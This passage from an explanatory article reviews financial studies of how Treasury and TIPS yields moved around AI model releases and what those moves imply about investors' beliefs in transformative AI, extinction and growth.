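For each release, they measure how zero-coupon yields on ordinary Treasuries and TIPS change from 30 trading days before it to 30 trading days after, about six weeks on either side. They also try windows of 15 trading days. The windows start before the release because some outsiders see a model early. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many windows overlap. The main results therefore come from a regression that treats each day's change in yields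 as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases.

Yields move a lot for other reasons, so a fall around the 30 release dates could be chance. Andrews and Farboodi check this with a permutation test. They draw 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and count how often these produce an equally large change. The test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is as good as random, which would be false if one company's release prompted its rivals to hurry. A time-shift test does not need that assumption. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole yield series by up to 199 trading days in either direction. Because it needs a long stretch of data after the last release, it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

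A release can also disappoint, so the paper separates good news about AI progress from bad using Metaculus users' median forecast of when the first general AI system will arrive. The forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

### Falling yields around good news

Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities around AI model releases and were still lower six weeks later. TIPS yields fell too. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. They account for the number of maturities tested.

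| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where forecasts moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where forecasts moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong in the 15-day windows and weaker in the 30-day windows, which include more unrelated news. The falls in yields are concentrated around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, so a rank correlation across the releases provides a further check. In the 15-day windows, yields fell more when forecasts moved further forward, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for the ten-year TIPS yield. In the 30-day windows, the correlation is only 0.22, which could easily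 be chance.

Other events near the release dates could also have lowered yields. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1, and banking panics lower Treasury yields. Dropping any one date makes little difference to the results. Dropping two or three never reverses the falls around the 17 releases, though it can make them statistically insignificant. At longer maturities, the falls also remain significant after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

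The fall in yields is surprising, because they should have risen if faster progress made explosive growth or extinction more likely. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the first version of the paper, concluded that new models had led investors to expect less growth, to fear extinction less, or both. In September 2025, the blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of a later version and answered "No" to the question in its title, whether markets believe in transformative AI. The 2026 version concludes that investors may take the possibility seriously, since news about AI moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to it. That inference is reasonable if the releases caused the falls, but it doesn't show what investors believe.

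Yields also did not rise around the 13 releases that pushed forecasts back. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases may have been mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Almost all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was already above 95% by the autumn of 2023.

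### From forward rates to beliefs

To turn the falls into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi use forward rates on TIPS for loans that start in year 10 and end between years 11 and 20. Leaving out the first ten years allows for a transition before AI has its long-run effect on growth. With power utility, the forward rate from year 10 to year h is roughly

f = ρ + arrival rate + γg − ½γ²(h − 10) × Var + other influences

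The arrival rate is the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance after year 10. The term g is expected growth after year 10, and Var measures how unsure investors are about that growth. The other influences include everything about future consumption that is unrelated to AI.

The estimate for each forward rate is its average change around the releases minus its average change around all dates in the sample. This difference-in-differences removes ρ and the other influences as long as they change by the same average amount around releases as at other times. If the model is right, the estimates form a straight line when plotted against h − 10. The slope reflects changes in uncertainty, because doubt about a lasting growth rate matters more over longer periods. The intercept, which is the line's height at h = 10, reflects changes in expected growth and in the arrival rate.

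The estimated slope is close to zero and well within the range that random dates produce. The intercept is −0.098 percentage points, lower than about 99% of the values from random dates. The contributions of growth and arrival to the intercept can't be separated in the model, so the table shows what it would imply if only one of them had changed. The rows for γ = 1 and γ = 0.5 rescale the paper's result, which uses γ = 2.

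| If only this changed | Fall per release | Fall over 30 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | 0.098 points a year | 2.93 points a year |
| Expected growth, γ = 2 | 0.049 points a year | 1.47 points a year |
| Expected growth, γ = 1 | 0.098 points a year | 2.93 points a year |
| Expected growth, γ = 0.5 | 0.20 points a year | 5.9 points a year |

The totals are only a rough guide to scale because the windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the period contains only about 800, so an average day falls inside more than two windows. The inversion uses simple averages instead of the regression, so it doesn't separate the effects of neighbouring releases.

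The slope captures uncertainty about how fast the economy will grow in the long run, so a flat slope doesn't rule out other kinds of uncertainty. If a release makes people worry about losing their jobs, they may expect their own consumption to vary more every year, which would lower all the forward rates equally and so lower the intercept. With γ at 2, raising the standard deviation of a household's yearly consumption growth from 15% to 15.2% would lower forward rates by 0.098 points. A rise from 15% to 19.3% would account for all 2.93 points with no change in expected growth or the arrival rate.

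### Why the changes don't fit the levels

An arrival rate can't be negative, so if it fell by 2.93 percentage points, investors must have started with a rate of at least 2.93% a year. That implies at least a 26% chance of arrival over ten years (1 − 0.9707¹⁰). The inversion covers only the period after year 10, so for an investor at the time of ChatGPT's release, those ten years would run from about 2032 to 2042.

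An arrival rate of 2.93% a year is hard to reconcile with the view that low yields in 2022 showed that investors put the probability of transformative AI near zero. It is close to the 3% to 4% a year that Chow and colleagues took from the Cotra forecast for the same period, and they thought yields strongly suggested that investors did not share that forecast. At the end of 2022, the ten-year and 30-year real yields were both 1.6%, so the forward rate for the twenty years between them was also 1.6%. An arrival rate of 2.93% would have added about three points to that forward rate. Without the prospect of transformative AI, investors would have had to accept a real return of about −1.4% a year on a loan from 2032 to 2052.

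The years since then don't fit either. If the arrival rate had fallen from 2.93% to zero, the 30-year yield should have fallen by about two percentage points. Instead it rose from 1.6% to 2.75% by March 2026, so the baseline would have had to rise by more than three points in a little over three years. The baseline can move quickly, as it did in 2022, but this rise would have been larger, and nobody would have noticed either it or the collapse in expectations of extinction or abundance that partly offset it.

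Attributing the falls to growth avoids the problem that the probability of arrival can't go below zero, but it implies strange growth forecasts. Investors who initially expected growth of 1.8% a year would have ended up expecting 0.3% if γ is 2, or −1.1% if γ is 1. According to Halperin, professional forecasters' long-run growth expectations hardly moved. If the fall is split equally between growth and arrival, the initial probability of arrival within ten years must still have been at least 14%.

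Around the 17 good-news releases, the ten-year yield fell, and TIPS yields fell most at the shortest maturities. This counts against the argument that good news about AI made investors expect it sooner, moving the risk out of the period the inversion covers. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of extinction between years 10 and 20, and a release convinces them that the same risk falls within the next ten years instead. The forward rate for the second decade would drop by 2.2 points, but the ten-year yield would rise by just as much.

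A better reply is that beliefs may have recovered between releases. The difference-in-differences compares release windows with average dates, so it measures a fall relative to the usual drift. If investors became a little more worried or hopeful before each release and a little less so around it, the arrival rate could have stayed near zero, and the 26% would not follow. But this pattern requires investors to make the same mistake about 30 times. Anyone who noticed it could have bought long bonds before each release and profited on average, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that bond markets use information about AI well.

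Both calculations use the same model, in which a single representative investor has power utility and owns a safe bond. With an ordinary baseline, the level of yields in 2022 implies a low probability of transformative AI, but the changes since then imply that the probability fell from a value that was not low. A forecaster can't use the first result to dismiss short timelines and also treat the second as a measure of declining belief in AI. The results would not conflict if yields fell through channels outside the model, such as gains that go to people who save heavily or tax revenue that makes Treasuries safer. But those channels may also have affected the level of yields, in which case the inversion formula would give the wrong probability for the level too.

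### Testing for extinction and abundance

Andrews and Farboodi also test whether changes in the probability of extinction or abundance explain all the movement in yields. They use the ratio between the prices of an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS that pay on the same date. The probability of those futures cancels out of this ratio. If a release lowers the chance of extinction within 20 years from 10% to 5%, the prices of both 20-year bonds rise by 5.6%, and the ratio doesn't change.

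The ratio did change in the data, as Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS. At maturities of nine years or more, the change was larger than is usual around random dates. The paper therefore rejects the hypothesis that changes in the probability of extinction or abundance alone caused the yield changes. It notes that the direction of the change suggests lower expectations of long-run inflation.

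The test rules out a single explanation for both kinds of bond, but it can't be used to divide the −0.098 points between growth and arrival, because that figure comes from TIPS alone. Lower expected inflation raises the price of an ordinary Treasury but doesn't affect the price of a TIPS. If investors revised their inflation forecasts and also became less afraid of extinction, the ratio would move even if the whole fall in TIPS yields came from the arrival rate. The ratio would also move if investors demanded a larger premium for holding TIPS, which are harder to sell.

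### Open-weight models

All the flagship models in the main sample are closed, so only the company that made them can run or modify them. Other companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and adapt the models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeated the study with 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases, adding models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

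Fifteen trading days after a closed model release, the 30-year Treasury yield was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below its trend, while after an open release it was 0.11 to 0.15 points above it. The 30-year TIPS yield moved less, falling 0.07 to 0.10 points after closed releases and rising 0.07 to 0.09 points after open ones. The evidence for each TIPS effect on its own is weak, but the difference between them is statistically significant.

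The average effect on yields is close to zero when closed and open releases are pooled. If the middle of each TIPS range is right, the 24 closed releases lowered the yield by about 2 points in total and the 23 open ones raised it by about 1.8. Because these effects nearly cancel, investors would not need to have started with a high arrival rate, which would remove most of the conflict between yield changes and yield levels. But there would also be almost no overall change in belief to explain.

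In the simple model, the result would mean that closed releases make extinction, abundance or rapid growth less likely and open ones make them more likely. Some people think open models are more dangerous because users can remove their safeguards. Björkegren also suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that open models let many more firms build their own systems, and those firms may borrow to do so. Either way, open and closed releases that show similar technical progress move yields in opposite directions, so the movements probably don't reflect beliefs about progress alone.

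The two studies also disagree about whether yields move differently around releases that brought the Metaculus forecast of general AI forward and those that pushed it back. Björkegren finds no meaningful difference, and neither a model's Arena score nor its distance from the best model available explains the results. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fall around good news, but the statistical evidence is weaker. With so few releases, the results depend heavily on which companies are included.

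The magnitudes are also unstable across versions of the Andrews and Farboodi paper. According to Björkegren's summary of an earlier version, releases in 2023 and 2024 alone implied a total fall of 3 points in the yearly arrival rate. Kung and colleagues count 17 releases in that version, so the average fall was about 0.18 points per release. The 2026 version adds 13 release dates, but its estimate per release is only a little over half as large, so the total is almost the same.

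### Shorter windows

A window of 61 trading days contains nearly three months of inflation reports, central bank decisions and political news. Christensen and Rudebusch object that such news could bias the results in either direction. They use only the three days around each of 26 releases up to September 2025, because they think investors with money at stake react quickly. They also change the release date of Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 30, 2025 to December 11, 2024, the date in Google's records.

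The ten-year TIPS yield still fell on the 75 trading days inside these windows, by an average of 0.013 percentage points a day, or almost a full point in total. The result is only marginally significant, but it makes it less likely that unrelated news in the longer windows produced the whole pattern. In a similar check on the earlier set of releases, Kung and colleagues report that the ten-year nominal yield fell by 0.066 points over three days and 0.09 over fifteen.

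Christensen and Rudebusch then use four models to strip out premiums and estimate how much of the decline reflects the real short-term rates that investors expect in the long run. They find that the expected rate for years 5 to 10 fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around the releases, while the forward TIPS yield for the same years fell by about 0.63 points. If the models are right, premiums account for between 44% and 63% of the fall in the yield. If premiums also explain a similar share of the fall in the later forward rates that Andrews and Farboodi use, the total fall in the arrival rate would be between 1.1 and 1.6 points instead of 2.93. Investors would then need to have started with at least a 10% to 15% chance of arrival within ten years, instead of 26%.
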